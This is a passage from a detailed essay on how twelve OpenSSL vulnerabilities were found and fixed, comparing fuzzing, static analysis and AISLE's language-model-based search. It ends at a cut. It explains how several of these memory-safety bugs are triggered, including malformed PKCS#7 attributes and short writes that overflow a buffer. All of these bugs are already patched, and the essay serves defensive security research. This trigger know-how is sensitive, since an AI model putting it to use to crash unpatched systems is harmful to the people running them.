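This flaw was much easier to find by passing the fuzzer's bytes straight to the Punycode decoder. Hanno Böck, who had rediscovered Heartbleed with AFL, wrote a harness that did this without certificates, and libFuzzer found the error in about a second. Valsorda printed the harness in *Why Did the OpenSSL Punycode Vulnerability Happen* to show how simple it was. Its body sets up a buffer, calls one function and returns.

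Valsorda, who had run the vulnerability reporting programme for the Go language, was disappointed that nobody had fuzzed a new parser written in C. The coverage study was more forgiving and suggested that people had assumed the certificate harness could reach every parser it involved. That assumption was understandable, but the parser was a documented function that took a string and a buffer, so testing it separately required hardly any preparation. OpenSSL now has a Punycode harness that does much the same as Böck's (OpenSSL, 2022).

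Harnesses for inner functions can pass combinations of values that no real caller would, so a developer must work out whether a crash could happen in an application. A harness that starts from the public interface produces fewer such false alarms, but the fuzzer's inputs must pass every earlier check before reaching the inner function.

### The flaw found with AI-written harnesses

Google began using large language models to improve OSS-Fuzz in August 2023, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. The models wrote harnesses for functions that existing harnesses did not cover, and conventional fuzzers then ran the new harnesses. In November 2024, Google (2024) announced that the method had extended coverage to more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects. In the project with the largest gain, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. SC Media reported that Google's code-bison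 model wrote the harnesses that found new vulnerabilities.

The work revealed 26 vulnerabilities, including CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL. Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix a month later. It was an out-of-bounds access in code for an uncommon family of elliptic curves, and a program was at risk only if it accepted unusual curve parameters from an untrusted source. Google believed the flaw had probably been present for two decades.

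According to Google, the flaw "wouldn't have been discoverable with existing fuzz targets written by humans". This claim covers only the fuzz targets, or harnesses, that people had already written. An engineer who knew which function to test could presumably have written a suitable one. The model made it practical to write harnesses for many functions without knowing in advance which ones mattered, and the fuzzer found the error by the same method as before.

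Another of Google's examples involves cJSON, a library that reads the JSON data format. People had already written a harness for one of its functions, but an AI-generated harness found a new vulnerability in the same function. So one harness can miss errors that another finds by calling the same function differently.

Google also wrote in the announcement that the projects with the 26 vulnerabilities had already received "hundreds of thousands of hours" of fuzzing. It did not specify whether each project had received that much, and it gave no separate total for OpenSSL. AISLE's larger figure, "millions of CPU-hours", is best treated as the company's own estimate. It could be right, since many organisations fuzz OpenSSL and have continued to do so since 2024. But neither total is much evidence of whether fuzzing could have found a particular flaw. The CMS harness, for example, did not decrypt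 messages, so running it for longer would not have tested the decryption code.

### Comparing the answers of different libraries

Fuzzers can also look for wrong results if they have something to compare them with. Cryptofuzz, a tool by the security researcher Guido Vranken, turns the fuzzer's bytes into a request, such as "encrypt this message with this key in this mode", and sends it to several cryptography libraries. If two libraries return different results, one of them may have a bug. This method is called differential fuzzing.

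Suppose a library encrypts the first 16 bytes of a 20-byte message and returns the last four unchanged. A sanitizer doesn't detect the error because the library doesn't misuse memory. Cryptofuzz compares the output with that of a second library, which encrypts all 20 bytes, and reports the mismatch. Valsorda described similar tests of Go's standard library. They combined numbers likely to cause trouble in arithmetic and compared the results with those of an implementation known to be correct.

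The comparison works best for operations with only one right answer, such as computing a hash. It is less useful for damaged files, because one library may reject a file that another tolerates even when neither has a security flaw. Someone must also add each operation to the tool, and the fuzzer must call it in a way that triggers the error. If a public function bypasses a faulty internal routine, comparing its output won't expose the routine's errors.

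Libraries with a common ancestor can also contain the same mistake. OpenSSL and LibreSSL shared several of the flaws in this series, so matching results from the two would have been weak evidence that either was correct. A test that decrypts an encrypted message and compares it with the original can miss errors too, because if encryption and decryption both skip the same bytes, the message comes back intact.

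### What static analysis can prove

Static analysis needs no harnesses or inputs. A tool such as Coverity reads the source code and traces possible paths through it. For example, if a function may return a NULL pointer, the tool can look for a caller that uses the pointer without checking it. It can also find memory that a program never releases, or variables that the program reads before setting them. Rarely used code is no harder to analyse, provided that the tool is configured to include it.

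Coverity has examined OpenSSL since February 2006, eight years before Heartbleed became public. Coverity Scan's *openssl/openssl* (2025) lists 696,693 lines of code analysed as of 14 December 2025, six weeks before the January release. By then the tool had reported 1,884 defects, of which developers had fixed 1,593 and only five were outstanding. The other 286, about 15%, were presumably warnings that the developers had dismissed as mistaken or harmless.

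This record suggests that OpenSSL's developers took the tool seriously. It also shows that a nearly empty list of warnings is weak evidence that few flaws remain, since AISLE had begun reporting vulnerabilities in OpenSSL about four months earlier.

Static analysis tools have to simplify because code has so many possible paths. A function with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ paths, or just over a million, and each function it calls adds more. A tool may analyse functions separately, with a short summary of what each one does, and lose the connection between a check in one function and a use of the data in another. Calls through function pointers make this worse because the tool may be unable to determine which function will run, which was one reason commercial tools missed Heartbleed.

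A warning can also depend on several assumptions. For example, a warning that an attacker can crash a program might be correct only if a value comes from outside, an earlier function accepts it, an optional field is absent, a later function returns NULL and no caller checks for this. If each of these five assumptions had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and about two-thirds of such warnings would be false alarms.

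Developers soon lose patience with a tool that is usually wrong, so its makers suppress warnings that rest on too many uncertain steps. This also hides some real flaws. A reviewer can investigate one suspicious path in detail, but doing so for every path a tool might report would take far too long.

Ammann and colleagues found that OpenSSL's code often mixed signed and unsigned integers and passed large integer types to functions that expected smaller ones. Either can cause a serious error when a value does not fit. A compiler can warn about every such conversion, but most are harmless, and the consultants identified no security problem from them during the audit. A developer who turns on the warnings in such a codebase must sort through many harmless conversions to find a dangerous one.

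Tools also need a specification of what the code is supposed to do. The consultants noted that most of OpenSSL's internal functions had no documentation, so reviewers had to guess what each function required from its caller. A static analyser lacks this information too. Without a rule that an ASN.1 value's type label determines how a program may use the value, it has no general basis for reporting a missing type check.

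The consultants ran three other static analysis tools, CodeQL, Semgrep and Cppcheck, on OpenSSL 3.1.2, which contained eight of the twelve flaws. They recorded no problems from CodeQL or Semgrep, but Cppcheck led them to an AES function whose behaviour depended on the compiler. When sorting through the warnings, they concentrated on the new provider architecture, so one of the tools may have flagged a line in the older code that nobody had time to follow up.

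## How AISLE's system searched OpenSSL

AISLE began searching OpenSSL in August 2025 with a system built on large language models, which are AI models trained on huge amounts of text and code. The company was about six months into its research and had not yet announced itself publicly. According to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, it found no benchmark demanding enough to test the system, so it turned to software in everyday use. OpenSSL was a good test because its developers would judge every report themselves.

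### What the system does and what people do

In that post, Fort listed six steps: scanning, analysis, triage, building an exploit, writing a patch and verifying the patch. He did not explain how the system performs them, but their purposes are clear enough. Scanning and analysis find possible flaws in the source code and work out what conditions would trigger them. Triage discards false alarms and harmless flaws. When useful and possible, the system then builds an exploit, a test that triggers the flaw. AISLE's product page, *AI That Secures the World's Critical Software*, mentions checking patches with the project's own automatic tests and with new tests that AI agents write and run in an isolated environment. The page describes the current product, which may differ from the system of 2025.

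Triage matters because language models raise many false alarms. The blogger clearbluejar tried a simple scanner with models that run on a local computer. The models found a known vulnerability but also reported 30 false positives. Adding a stage that checked whether the suspicious code was reachable cut the false positives to five and kept the real flaw.

The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received reports from people who had skipped this step. According to Fort, about a fifth of the reports to curl's reward programme in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text, and only 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, announced the end of the programme on 26 January 2026, the day before OpenSSL released its twelve fixes.

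Fort wrote that AISLE's staff chose the targets and supervised and improved the system, but did not search for vulnerabilities themselves. For high-profile projects such as OpenSSL, they also reviewed the reports and patches by hand, which in his experience rarely changed anything. In a press release, AISLE (2026) quoted him as saying that its research team had validated all twelve flaws. AISLE also called the OpenSSL developers' knowledge of the code "essential for validating findings and developing robust fixes". So when the company calls its system autonomous, it means the search, and people still checked the results before a fix reached users.

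### How a language model reads code

A fuzzer has to run the faulty code to find a bug, which may require a harness, a password or a particular processor. A language model can instead read the function's source code, along with the comments, the documentation and similar code elsewhere in the project. According to Anthropic, its Claude Opus 4.6 model finds bugs by looking through past fixes to find similar mistakes that were never repaired, spotting patterns that often cause problems, and working out which input would break a piece of logic.

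The first three flaws AISLE found in OpenSSL, in August 2025, show what reading code can reveal. One of them, CVE-2025-9230, was in the code that recovers a key from a password-encrypted CMS message, using a method from a published standard, RFC 3211. After decryption, the data starts with one byte for the key's length and three check bytes, followed by the key. A 32-byte block therefore has room for a key of at most 28 bytes. The code printed by AISLE (2025) shows that OpenSSL subtracted four from the stated length instead of adding it, so it accepted lengths of up to 36. Someone who knows the layout can see the mistake in a single line. The error had been there since 2009, but OpenSSL's CMS fuzzing harness never ran that line because it doesn't decrypt anything.

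CVE-2025-9231 affected SM2, a Chinese standard for digital signatures, on 64-bit ARM processors. The signatures were correct, but the time taken to compute them depended on secret numbers, and an attacker who measured it precisely might have recovered the private key. Neither a fuzzer that watches for crashes nor a comparison with another library's signatures would detect this. But the flaw is visible in the source code as a loop that branches on secret data, which cryptographers know to avoid.

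CVE-2025-9232 was a missing byte at the end of a copied internet address. It had an effect only if the user had set the `no_proxy` variable, so a fuzzer's harness would have had to set that variable first to trigger the bug.

Unlike a fuzzer, a reader can also find flaws by comparing the code with its documentation. One of the January flaws made OpenSSL's signing tool cut off large files, and Mráz noted that this contradicted the tool's manual.

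People can also find errors by all these methods, and many have. A language model can apply them to far more code than a reviewer has time for, including the long, uncertain paths that makers of static analysis tools prefer to suppress. It can also misread the code and describe a flaw that doesn't exist. A test that makes the program crash guards against this, since the crash doesn't depend on the model's analysis.

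It is much less clear how AISLE's system found any particular flaw. AISLE attributed the discovery of the RFC 3211 error to "deep analysis of memory access patterns and control flow", which could describe almost any method of examining a program.

### From August 2025 to January 2026

OpenSSL's advisories record when each report arrived, who sent it and who wrote the fix. The table takes its first three flaws from Mráz's advisory of 30 September 2025 and the rest from the one of 27 January 2026.

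| Reported | CVE | Reporter | Author of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2025 | CVE-2025-9230 | Fort | Fort, Viktor Dukhovni |
| 16 August | CVE-2025-9232 | Fort | Fort |
| 18 August | CVE-2025-9231 | Fort | Fort |
| 11 September | CVE-2025-11187 | Fort; later also Petr Šimeček; separately Hamza | Tomáš Mráz |
| 8 November | CVE-2025-66199 | Tomas Dulka, Fort | Dulka, Fort |
| 1 December | CVE-2025-68160 | Šimeček, Fort | Fort, Neil Horman |
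| 13 December | CVE-2025-15468 | Fort | Fort |
| 13 December | CVE-2025-15469 | Fort | Dukhovni |
| 14 December | CVE-2025-15467 | Fort | Igor Ustinov |
| 16 December | CVE-2025-69418 | Fort | Fort |
| 16 December | CVE-2025-69419 | Fort | Norbert Pocs |
| 16 December | CVE-2025-69420 | Luigino Camastra | Bob Beck |
| 21 December | CVE-2025-69421 | Camastra | Camastra |
| 8 January 2026 | CVE-2026-22795 | Camastra | Beck |
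| 8 January | CVE-2026-22796 | Camastra | Beck |

Fort, Šimeček, Dulka and Camastra all worked for AISLE. OpenSSL received reports of seven of the twelve January flaws within nine days in December. The seven were spread across the library, in parts including QUIC, CMS and timestamps. The report dates do not show when the system found each flaw, so it may have found them in a burst, or staff may have finished reviewing a backlog.

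OpenSSL took 44 days to publish a fix for the High-severity flaw, CVE-2025-15467, and 138 days for CVE-2025-11187. During those 138 days, Hamza of Metadust found CVE-2025-11187 independently and reported it on 14 October, 33 days after AISLE. Fort congratulated Hamza on "representing humanity", but the advisory does not specify which tools Hamza used or what each report contained. The flaw had two parts, an unchecked length and an unchecked data type, and AISLE sent a follow-up report in November, so it is unclear whether AISLE's first report covered both.

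The table also omits flaws that OpenSSL had not yet fixed. Fort writes in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE reported at least one more flaw on 6 January, which OpenSSL did not publish until April.

### Patches and flaws caught before release

OpenSSL used AISLE's patches for five of the twelve January flaws, all five rated Low. It credited Horman and Fort jointly for one of these patches, which fixed the line-buffering flaw CVE-2025-68160. People outside AISLE wrote the fixes for the High and Moderate flaws. AISLE says its proposals at least informed the other fixes. For example, OpenSSL kept the logic of AISLE's patch for the RFC 3211 error but rewrote the code for clarity.

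AISLE also found mistakes in code that OpenSSL had not yet released. Fort named four from 2025:

- a double-free, meaning that the program releases the same memory twice, in code for checking whether a certificate is still valid;
- a similar memory error in the handling of RSA encryption;
- a crash in functions that send and receive network messages;
- a command that did not always restrict access to a new private key file.

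AISLE's main account of the January release reports six flaws that OpenSSL fixed before the code reached users, but doesn't list them. Because they were fixed that early, none received a CVE.

Fort's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* reports that by February 2026 the system was also checking pull requests, the changes that programmers propose for OpenSSL. When someone proposed code for a new cipher, Mráz asked the system to review it. It raised six possible problems, including an out-of-bounds write. This is useful evidence about the system's abilities, since OpenSSL's developers could see its comments directly. However, it concerns new code, and a pull request contains much less to read than the whole library.

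### What OpenSSL confirms and what rests on AISLE's word

OpenSSL's advisories confirm the flaws, the dates AISLE reported them, and who wrote the fixes. They credit people by name and do not mention an AI system. In AISLE's press release, Mráz praised the quality of the reports and said AISLE had disclosed all twelve flaws, but did not comment on how the company found them.

Outsiders therefore have only AISLE's word for how autonomously the system worked. The same applies to Fort's statement that where an advisory credits an AISLE researcher with a fix, the AI system generated the patch and OpenSSL accepted it with at most minor changes. Both claims are plausible given the number and spread of the findings, but an outsider cannot tell how often an employee directed the system to a promising file, strengthened a weak lead or rewrote a report.

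AISLE's false-positive rate is even harder to assess. In *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, a conference talk for the company, Krivka and Vlcek (2026) put it below 5% across more than 500 verified vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Next Web pointed out in June 2026 that nobody had independently verified the figure.

A false-positive rate also depends on which stage it measures. Suppose a system flags 1,000 places in the code, triage and human reviewers discard 960 as mistaken, and two of the remaining 40 turn out to be wrong. The false-positive rate is 5% for the final reports and about 96% for the initial flags. AISLE has not specified which stage its figure describes.

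The company's product page gives a "true positive rate" of 91%. If this is the share of reports that are correct, 9% are wrong, which conflicts with a rate below 5%. In statistics, however, the term means the share of real flaws that a test detects, in which case the two figures would measure different things. Neither figure is specific to OpenSSL. Fort said only that "the majority" of the more than 30 further issues AISLE reported to curl were valid security issues.

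### What AISLE has not published

AISLE has not named the models it used. Fort told Axios that the company combines proprietary models with open-source ones it has trained further on its own security expertise (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026).

Intelligibberish's *AI Finds 12 Zero-Days in OpenSSL That Humans Missed for 25 Years* (2026) credits the discoveries to an analyzer "powered by Claude Opus 4.6" but gives no source. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Anthropic released that model on 5 February 2026. This was four weeks after AISLE's last report on the twelve flaws and nine days after OpenSSL published the fixes. In the week of the release, Fort wrote that AISLE's findings all predated Anthropic's announcement.

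The claim is almost certainly wrong. AISLE began its search six months before the model was released. Early access could in theory explain the last few reports, but there is no evidence that AISLE had it. The claim most likely comes from a mix-up, because Anthropic announced more than 500 vulnerabilities found with Opus 4.6 just after the OpenSSL release, and many people discussed the two together. AISLE may have used earlier Claude models, but it has not said so.

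The cost of the OpenSSL search is also unknown. AISLE advertises its system as ten times more cost-efficient than Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model for security work, but The Next Web noted that outsiders could hardly check this claim while Mythos was not on sale. Without figures for computing and staff time, nobody can compare the search's cost with that of the 2023 audit, which took nine engineer-weeks.

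AISLE has not published the reports that OpenSSL rejected or a list of the code that it searched without result. The rejected reports would show how much work the system made for OpenSSL's developers. A list of the searched code would help readers interpret the places where AISLE found nothing, which might be free of flaws, badly searched or not searched at all. The company called its work "a systematic analysis of OpenSSL's codebase", but others later found flaws that it had missed. Fort acknowledged that the true number of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL is unknown, so AISLE cannot tell what share it has found.

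### AISLE's commercial interest

AISLE sells the system, and Fort's account of the April 2026 release ends by offering it to readers. AISLE says it launched publicly on 16 October 2025, about two weeks after OpenSSL credited it with finding three flaws, its first. Secrecy about the system also has commercial value. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that the system around the models is the part competitors cannot easily copy, and AISLE has described that part least.

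In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026). Cohere announced on 13 November that it had completed the purchase, but did not disclose the price. Ondrej Vlcek, one of AISLE's founders, now runs a new business called Cohere Cyber, and Fort leads Cohere's research on AI security.

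## Missing type checks in signed messages, timestamps and key files

AISLE's Luigino Camastra reported four closely related flaws to OpenSSL. In three, the code reads a value from a message or file without checking its type, and in the fourth it uses a field that may be missing. In each case a malformed input can crash the program, and the repair takes only a few lines. The oldest flaw, CVE-2026-22796, came from SSLeay. A LibreSSL developer fixed it in that project's copy of the code in 2015, although popular accounts describe it as overlooked for 27 years.

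### How a true-or-false value becomes an address

Where a format leaves the type of a field open, OpenSSL keeps the value and its label in a structure called `ASN1_TYPE`, which the manual page OpenBSD's *ASN1_TYPE_new* describes. In simplified form it looks like this:

```c
struct ASN1_TYPE {
    int type;                       /* label: boolean, octet string, ... */
    union {
        int boolean;
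        ASN1_STRING *octet_string;  /* address of a string of bytes */
        ASN1_STRING *sequence;      /* address of encoded data */
    } value;
};
```

The members of a C union share the same memory. The compiler lets a programmer read any of them, whatever the value of `type`, so the programmer has to check it first.

A signed PKCS#7 message usually carries a list of attributes, one of which is a hash of the message. To verify the signature, OpenSSL hashes the message itself and compares the result with the stored hash. The function `PKCS7_digest_from_attributes` fetches the stored hash. Before the fix, it did this:

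```c
astype = get_attribute(attributes, messageDigest);
if (astype == NULL)
    return NULL;
return astype->value.octet_string;
```

Beck inserted two lines before the last one:

```c
if (astype->type != V_ASN1_OCTET_STRING)
    return NULL;
```

If a malformed message contains the boolean value "true" where the hash should be, OpenSSL stores it as the number 255, which the old function returned as the address of a string. Its caller, `PKCS7_signatureVerify`, checks only that the address is not NULL before trying to read the hash's length from it. There is no string at that address, so the program crashed. With the new check, the function returns NULL and the caller reports a missing hash, as it already did when the attribute was absent.

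Many other wrong types are harmless. OpenSSL uses the same structure for most kinds of string, so the old code could read a text string in place of the hash without crashing. A "false" value is also harmless because OpenSSL stores it as 0, which the caller treats as NULL. Someone who tried a few wrong types by hand could easily have missed the problem.

### The same omission in three other places

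A timestamp response is a signed statement from a server that certain data existed at a certain time. One of its attributes identifies the signer's certificate. This attribute has an older and a newer version, and OpenSSL has a separate function for each. Both functions checked that the attribute was present, then read it as a sequence, ASN.1's term for a group of items, without checking that it was one. This flaw is CVE-2025-69420. Beck (2026) noted in *Verify ASN1 object's types before attempting to access them* that the report concerned the function for the older version and that the newer one had the same error. The fix adds one condition to each function.

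CVE-2026-22795 is in the code that opens PKCS#12 files. A key or certificate in such a file can have a readable name and an identifier that links the key to its certificate. OpenSSL read the name as a text string and the identifier as an octet string without checking that either was labeled as that type. If the file was malformed, OpenSSL used a one-byte value as a memory address, so the address could only be between 0 and 255. According to OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* (2026), most modern operating systems leave that region of memory unmapped, so an attacker could reliably crash the program but do nothing else. OpenSSL now rejects such files.

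CVE-2025-69421 involves a missing value rather than a mislabelled one. A malformed PKCS#12 file can omit the data from an encrypted section. When that happened, the function `PKCS12_unpack_p7encdata` passed a NULL pointer to the decryption function, which used it without checking it. The fix adds five lines in FreeBSD's combined patch for the January flaws.

OpenSSL rated all four flaws Low, partly because they only cause crashes. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-22796* (2026), CISA scored the PKCS#7 flaw 5.3 out of 10 and recorded no exploitation on the day of publication. Siemens later listed a Linux-based module for its S7-1500 industrial controllers as affected, so the old interface still matters to some users.

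### Why the code looked correct

The old PKCS#7 function fetches an attribute and returns its value, assuming without a check that the hash is an octet string. The code looks careful because it handles the case where the attribute is absent. The standard requires the hash to be an octet string, so tests with valid messages never expose the missing type check.

To notice the error, a reviewer has to ask which code compares the label with what the standard requires. The ASN.1 decoder cannot make this comparison because the format leaves the field's type open. `get_attribute` does not make it either. It compares only the identifier of each attribute with the one requested, and then returns the first value.

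A reviewer who starts from `PKCS7_signatureVerify` has even less information, because it receives a pointer declared as an octet string, without the type label stored in the `ASN1_TYPE`. The short function in between is the last convenient place to check the type, and a reviewer would have to read all three functions together to see that none of them does.

In CVE-2025-69421, either the caller or the decryption function could reasonably be responsible for checking for a missing value, so someone reading one of them could assume that the other did it.

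CentOS's *pk7 doit*, a copy of OpenSSL's source, shows that a function near the top of the same file, `PKCS7_get_octet_string`, does compare the label before it reads the value. The programmers evidently knew the rule, even though a function more than a thousand lines further down breaks it.

### Who worked on these files

| CVE | File | Origin of the file | Repair in LibreSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
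| CVE-2026-22796 | pk7_doit.c | SSLeay, 1998 or earlier | July 2015 |
| CVE-2025-69420 | ts_rsp_verify.c | Written for OpenSSL in 2002 | Older attribute version years earlier, the rest on 27 January 2026 |
| CVE-2026-22795 | p12_kiss.c | 1999 | 27 January 2026 |
| CVE-2025-69421 | p12_decr.c | 1999 | 27 January 2026 |

*ts_rsp_verify.c* (Glozik, 2023) dates the timestamp code to 2002 and gives a copyright year of 2006. When SUSE applied Beck's patch to its older package, based on version 1.0.2p, the patch replaced an existing line, so 1.0.2 very probably contained the same incomplete check. If that line was part of the original code, the flaw had been in OpenSSL for almost twenty years.

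Young's PKCS#7 file is old, but the history of LibreSSL's copy includes several repairs that came from OpenSSL or that both projects needed. In May 2014 David Ramos reported to both projects that the code used the result of `PKCS7_get_octet_string` without checking for NULL. A 2019 repair stopped attackers from learning about encrypted messages by watching how decryption failed, and one in 2023 added missing error checks. The people involved were all looking for problems other than a wrong type label.

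OpenSSL came closest on 19 March 2015, when it published two related flaws in a single advisory. In the first, CVE-2015-0286, the function `ASN1_TYPE_cmp` crashed when comparing two boolean `ASN1_TYPE` values, according to the description reproduced in a NetBSD update by riz (2015). The function treated the booleans as pointers, as the PKCS#7 code did. OpenSSL rated the flaw Moderate because a malformed certificate could crash any program that verified it.

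The second was CVE-2015-0289, a group of crashes in PKCS#7 code when a message had no content. Michal Zalewski of Google, who wrote the fuzzer AFL, reported it. In *PKCS#7*, Kasper repaired the functions that handle untrusted data during parsing, decryption and verification, and wrote that correcting all the low-level functions "requires further work". `PKCS7_digest_from_attributes` runs during verification, but the repair dealt with missing content and left the function's type error in place. In one release, OpenSSL's developers therefore fixed one misread boolean in an `ASN1_TYPE` and unsafe assumptions in pk7_doit.c, but missed another misread boolean in that file.

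### The fix of July 2015

LibreSSL adopted both repairs on the day of the advisory. Four months later, a developer with the username miod was working through Coverity's warnings about the same file. Miod removed dead code on 15 July and added a check for a failed memory allocation on 18 July. Both commits cite Coverity warning numbers. On 19 July miod added the missing type check, with the commit message "Verify ASN1 objects types before attempting to access them as a particular type". This commit cites no warning, so miod probably noticed the error while reading the surrounding code. The September 2015 version of Young's file in LibreSSL contains the same two-line check that OpenSSL added in 2026.

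A person found the error behind CVE-2026-22796 after about 17 years and published the fix in LibreSSL, so HackingPassion's *AI Finds 12 OpenSSL Vulnerabilities Including a 27-Year-Old Bug* is wrong to conclude that "It took an AI to find it." OpenSSL went without the fix for another ten and a half years. LibreSSL's message about the change did not mention a crash or a security problem, and there is no sign that anyone sent it to OpenSSL. AISLE has not said whether its system compared OpenSSL with its forks, which would have exposed the difference directly.

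It is also unclear how the flaw was finally found in OpenSSL. Camastra reported the timestamp flaw on 16 December. Beck, who had worked on LibreSSL since 2014, gave the timestamp patch almost the same title as miod's commit. Beck's patch for the PKCS#7 and PKCS#12 flaws linked to a LibreSSL commit that had already fixed some of the errors. The patch also included "the other fixes in that commit" and more from a scan of the source code for the same pattern.

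Both of Beck's patches are dated 7 January 2026, one day before OpenSSL recorded Camastra's reports of the PKCS#7 and PKCS#12 flaws. The date is only weak evidence that Beck knew of the flaws before those reports, because Git, the system that stores OpenSSL's history, keeps the original time when a programmer amends a patch. Beck may have extended the timestamp patch after hearing from Camastra. Or the December report may have led Beck to LibreSSL's old fix, and from there to the other two flaws, while Camastra was finding them independently. OpenSSL credits Camastra with both flaws, and Mráz had to correct the January advisory to include them.

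### Would fuzzing have found them?

These flaws met two of the four conditions for finding a flaw, those concerning the build and the oracle. The code is ordinary C that standard builds contain on any processor. A read from an address below 256 crashes the program, and every fuzzer detects that.

However, before 2026, very probably no harness in OpenSSL's source code verified signed messages or timestamps, or opened key files. The crashes happen only when a program does one of these things. The ASN.1 harness may well have decoded some messages and files with a boolean in the wrong place, but decoding them is harmless. Outsiders may have had private harnesses that did these things too, but if so, they did not report these crashes.

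Even with a harness, the fuzzer would have had to produce the right input. For the PKCS#7 flaw, that input does not need a valid signature, because OpenSSL reads the stored hash, which triggers the crash, before it checks the signature. The certificate can be a harder obstacle, because when an application calls `PKCS7_dataVerify`, OpenSSL first checks that the signer's certificate leads back to a trusted authority. A developer could get past this check by marking a fixed test certificate as trusted in the harness and giving the fuzzer a message signed with it.

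The fuzzer would then have to turn the hash into a boolean. A boolean must be exactly one byte long and a typical hash has 32, so the fuzzer must change the label, remove 31 bytes and correct the length of every item that encloses the hash, or the decoder will reject the message. Random changes seldom get all of this right at once. A fuzzer that understands ASN.1, or a starting example with an unusual attribute, would make this much easier.

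Timestamps need similar preparation. Flutter's *ts rsp verify* is a copy of OpenSSL's code from before the fix. In it, the function just above the faulty one checks that the signer's certificate is valid for timestamping. PKCS#12 files usually have a password-based integrity check, which fails after almost any change unless the harness recalculates it. The harness OpenSSL added for this format in 2026 can in principle reach both PKCS#12 flaws.

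### Searching for the pattern

Finding the first of these errors requires some knowledge of the format and of three or four functions, but finding the next is much easier. A developer can search the source for every place that reads the `value` of an `ASN1_TYPE` and check whether the code tests `type` first. This works for both timestamps and key files and requires little knowledge of either. Beck's scan also found an unchecked read in OpenSSL's command-line TLS client. The value there comes from text that OpenSSL itself has just converted, and OpenSSL did not assign the error a CVE.

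LibreSSL's developers used this kind of type check in 2015 but did not add it everywhere. Their copy of the PKCS#12 parser, OpenBSD's *p12_kiss.c*, read the name without a type check until OpenBSD imported OpenSSL's fix in January 2026. In September 2022, Google's developers addressed a related type confusion by making BoringSSL check that certificate functions received the expected kind of string. They called the checks "Not comprehensive" and said they had covered the obvious cases.

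Fixes for missing fields also left a related flaw in place. In January 2024, *Add NULL checks where ContentInfo data can be NULL* (Caswell, 2024) fixed the empty-field crashes of CVE-2024-0727. The patch changed four files, including the one that contains `PKCS12_unpack_p7encdata`, but not p12_decr.c, which contains the decryption function. Two months later, *Add NULL check before accessing PKCS7 encrypted algorithm* (Lejčík, 2024) fixed another NULL dereference, which occurred when the command-line tool printed one of the project's own invalid test files. CVE-2025-69421, in the decryption function one call away from the code Caswell had corrected, remained for almost two more years.

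One likely reason for these partial searches is that developers usually start from a report of a particular crash and close the report once they have fixed the crash and added a test. Searching the whole library takes extra time, and in this case it was expected to find mainly more crashes in formats that the project considered outdated. Static analysis tools had no rule about type labels, so they did not do the search either. Even Beck's scan covered only one kind of mistake, and other researchers later found a different old flaw in the PKCS#7 function `PKCS7_verify()`.

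## Flaws that only unusual uses of the library trigger

Three of the twelve flaws cause harm only in programs that use OpenSSL in uncommon ways. CVE-2025-68160 is in an output filter written for VMS, CVE-2025-69419 is in a function that reads a key's display name, and CVE-2025-15468 is in a cipher lookup that few QUIC programs make. OpenSSL rated all three Low. A reviewer tracing what a web server or mail program normally does would be unlikely to reach any of them.

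### Long text without line breaks

OpenSSL handles input and output through objects called BIOs, which a program can link into a chain. Each BIO passes its data to the next, and the last might write to a file or network connection. The line-buffering filter is a BIO that collects text and passes it on one line at a time.

VMS needed such a filter because its files can consist of records, and every write creates a new record. A program that printed one line in three pieces would produce three records. Levitte restricted the filter to VMS at first because a release was close, and promised to enable it on other platforms afterwards. On Linux or Windows, a file is a plain sequence of bytes, however many writes produced it, so few programs there need the filter.

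The filter stores unfinished lines in a buffer of 10,240 bytes. The error is easier to follow with a buffer of 10 bytes. Suppose the buffer is empty and a program writes 25 bytes that contain no line break:

1. The text is too long for the buffer, so the filter offers all 25 bytes directly to the next BIO.
2. The next BIO accepts only 5 of them. Programmers call this a short write, and it is normal for a network connection that is temporarily congested.
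3. The filter treats the other 20 bytes as an unfinished line and copies them into the 10-byte buffer without checking whether they fit.
4. The last 10 bytes overwrite whatever lies after the buffer.

The rest would have fitted if the next BIO had accepted at least 15 bytes. If the text had ended with a line break, the filter would have kept offering the remainder until the next BIO had taken all of it. With the real buffer, a program could write 30,000 bytes and the next BIO could accept only 10,000. The filter would then copy the remaining 20,000 bytes, and 9,760 of them would land outside the buffer.

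The programmer knew about short writes, since the code before the fix handles them when the buffer already contains text. It copies only as much as fits, and after a short write it moves the leftover text to the front of the buffer. The unchecked copy at the end of the function is also safe as long as the next BIO accepts everything, because any text left by then is shorter than the free space. A reviewer who traces the function with an ordinary file in mind will find that it works.

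*Fix heap buffer overflow in BIO_f_linebuffer* (Horman, 2026) replaces the copy with a loop that fills the free space, writes out the full buffer and continues. It also corrects a typo in the comment directly above, which had "and" instead of "end". Both the typo and the unchecked copy are in an early version of the file, which still carries Young's copyright notice from the file that Levitte adapted.

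At least two people had worked on this function in the meantime. In 2016 or later, an OpenSSL developer found that the filter could mistake a line break just after the text for part of it, and Rich Salz reviewed the fix. That error was in the search for line breaks at the start of the function, so fixing it did not require anyone to check the copy at the end.

To trigger the overflow, a fuzzing harness would have had to put the filter in front of a BIO built to accept only part of each write, then write more than 10,240 bytes at once. Choosing a smaller buffer would not have reduced the number of bytes needed, because the filter ignores requests for a size below the default. AddressSanitizer would then have detected the overflow. There is no sign that any of OpenSSL's harnesses did this. The ASN.1 harness prints text, but to a null output that accepts everything. Before 2016, the builds that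 people fuzzed did not include the filter. With a BIO that accepts five bytes at a time, a single test with a long text would have exposed the flaw without a fuzzer.

Mráz justified the Low rating by arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control the circumstances and that the filter is unlikely to handle an attacker's data. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68160* also rates the flaw Low, because TLS connections in Red Hat's products do not use the filter by default. The score in MITRE's *Heap out-of-bounds write in BIO_f_linebuffer on short writes* is 4.7 out of 10.

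### A key whose name is "€"

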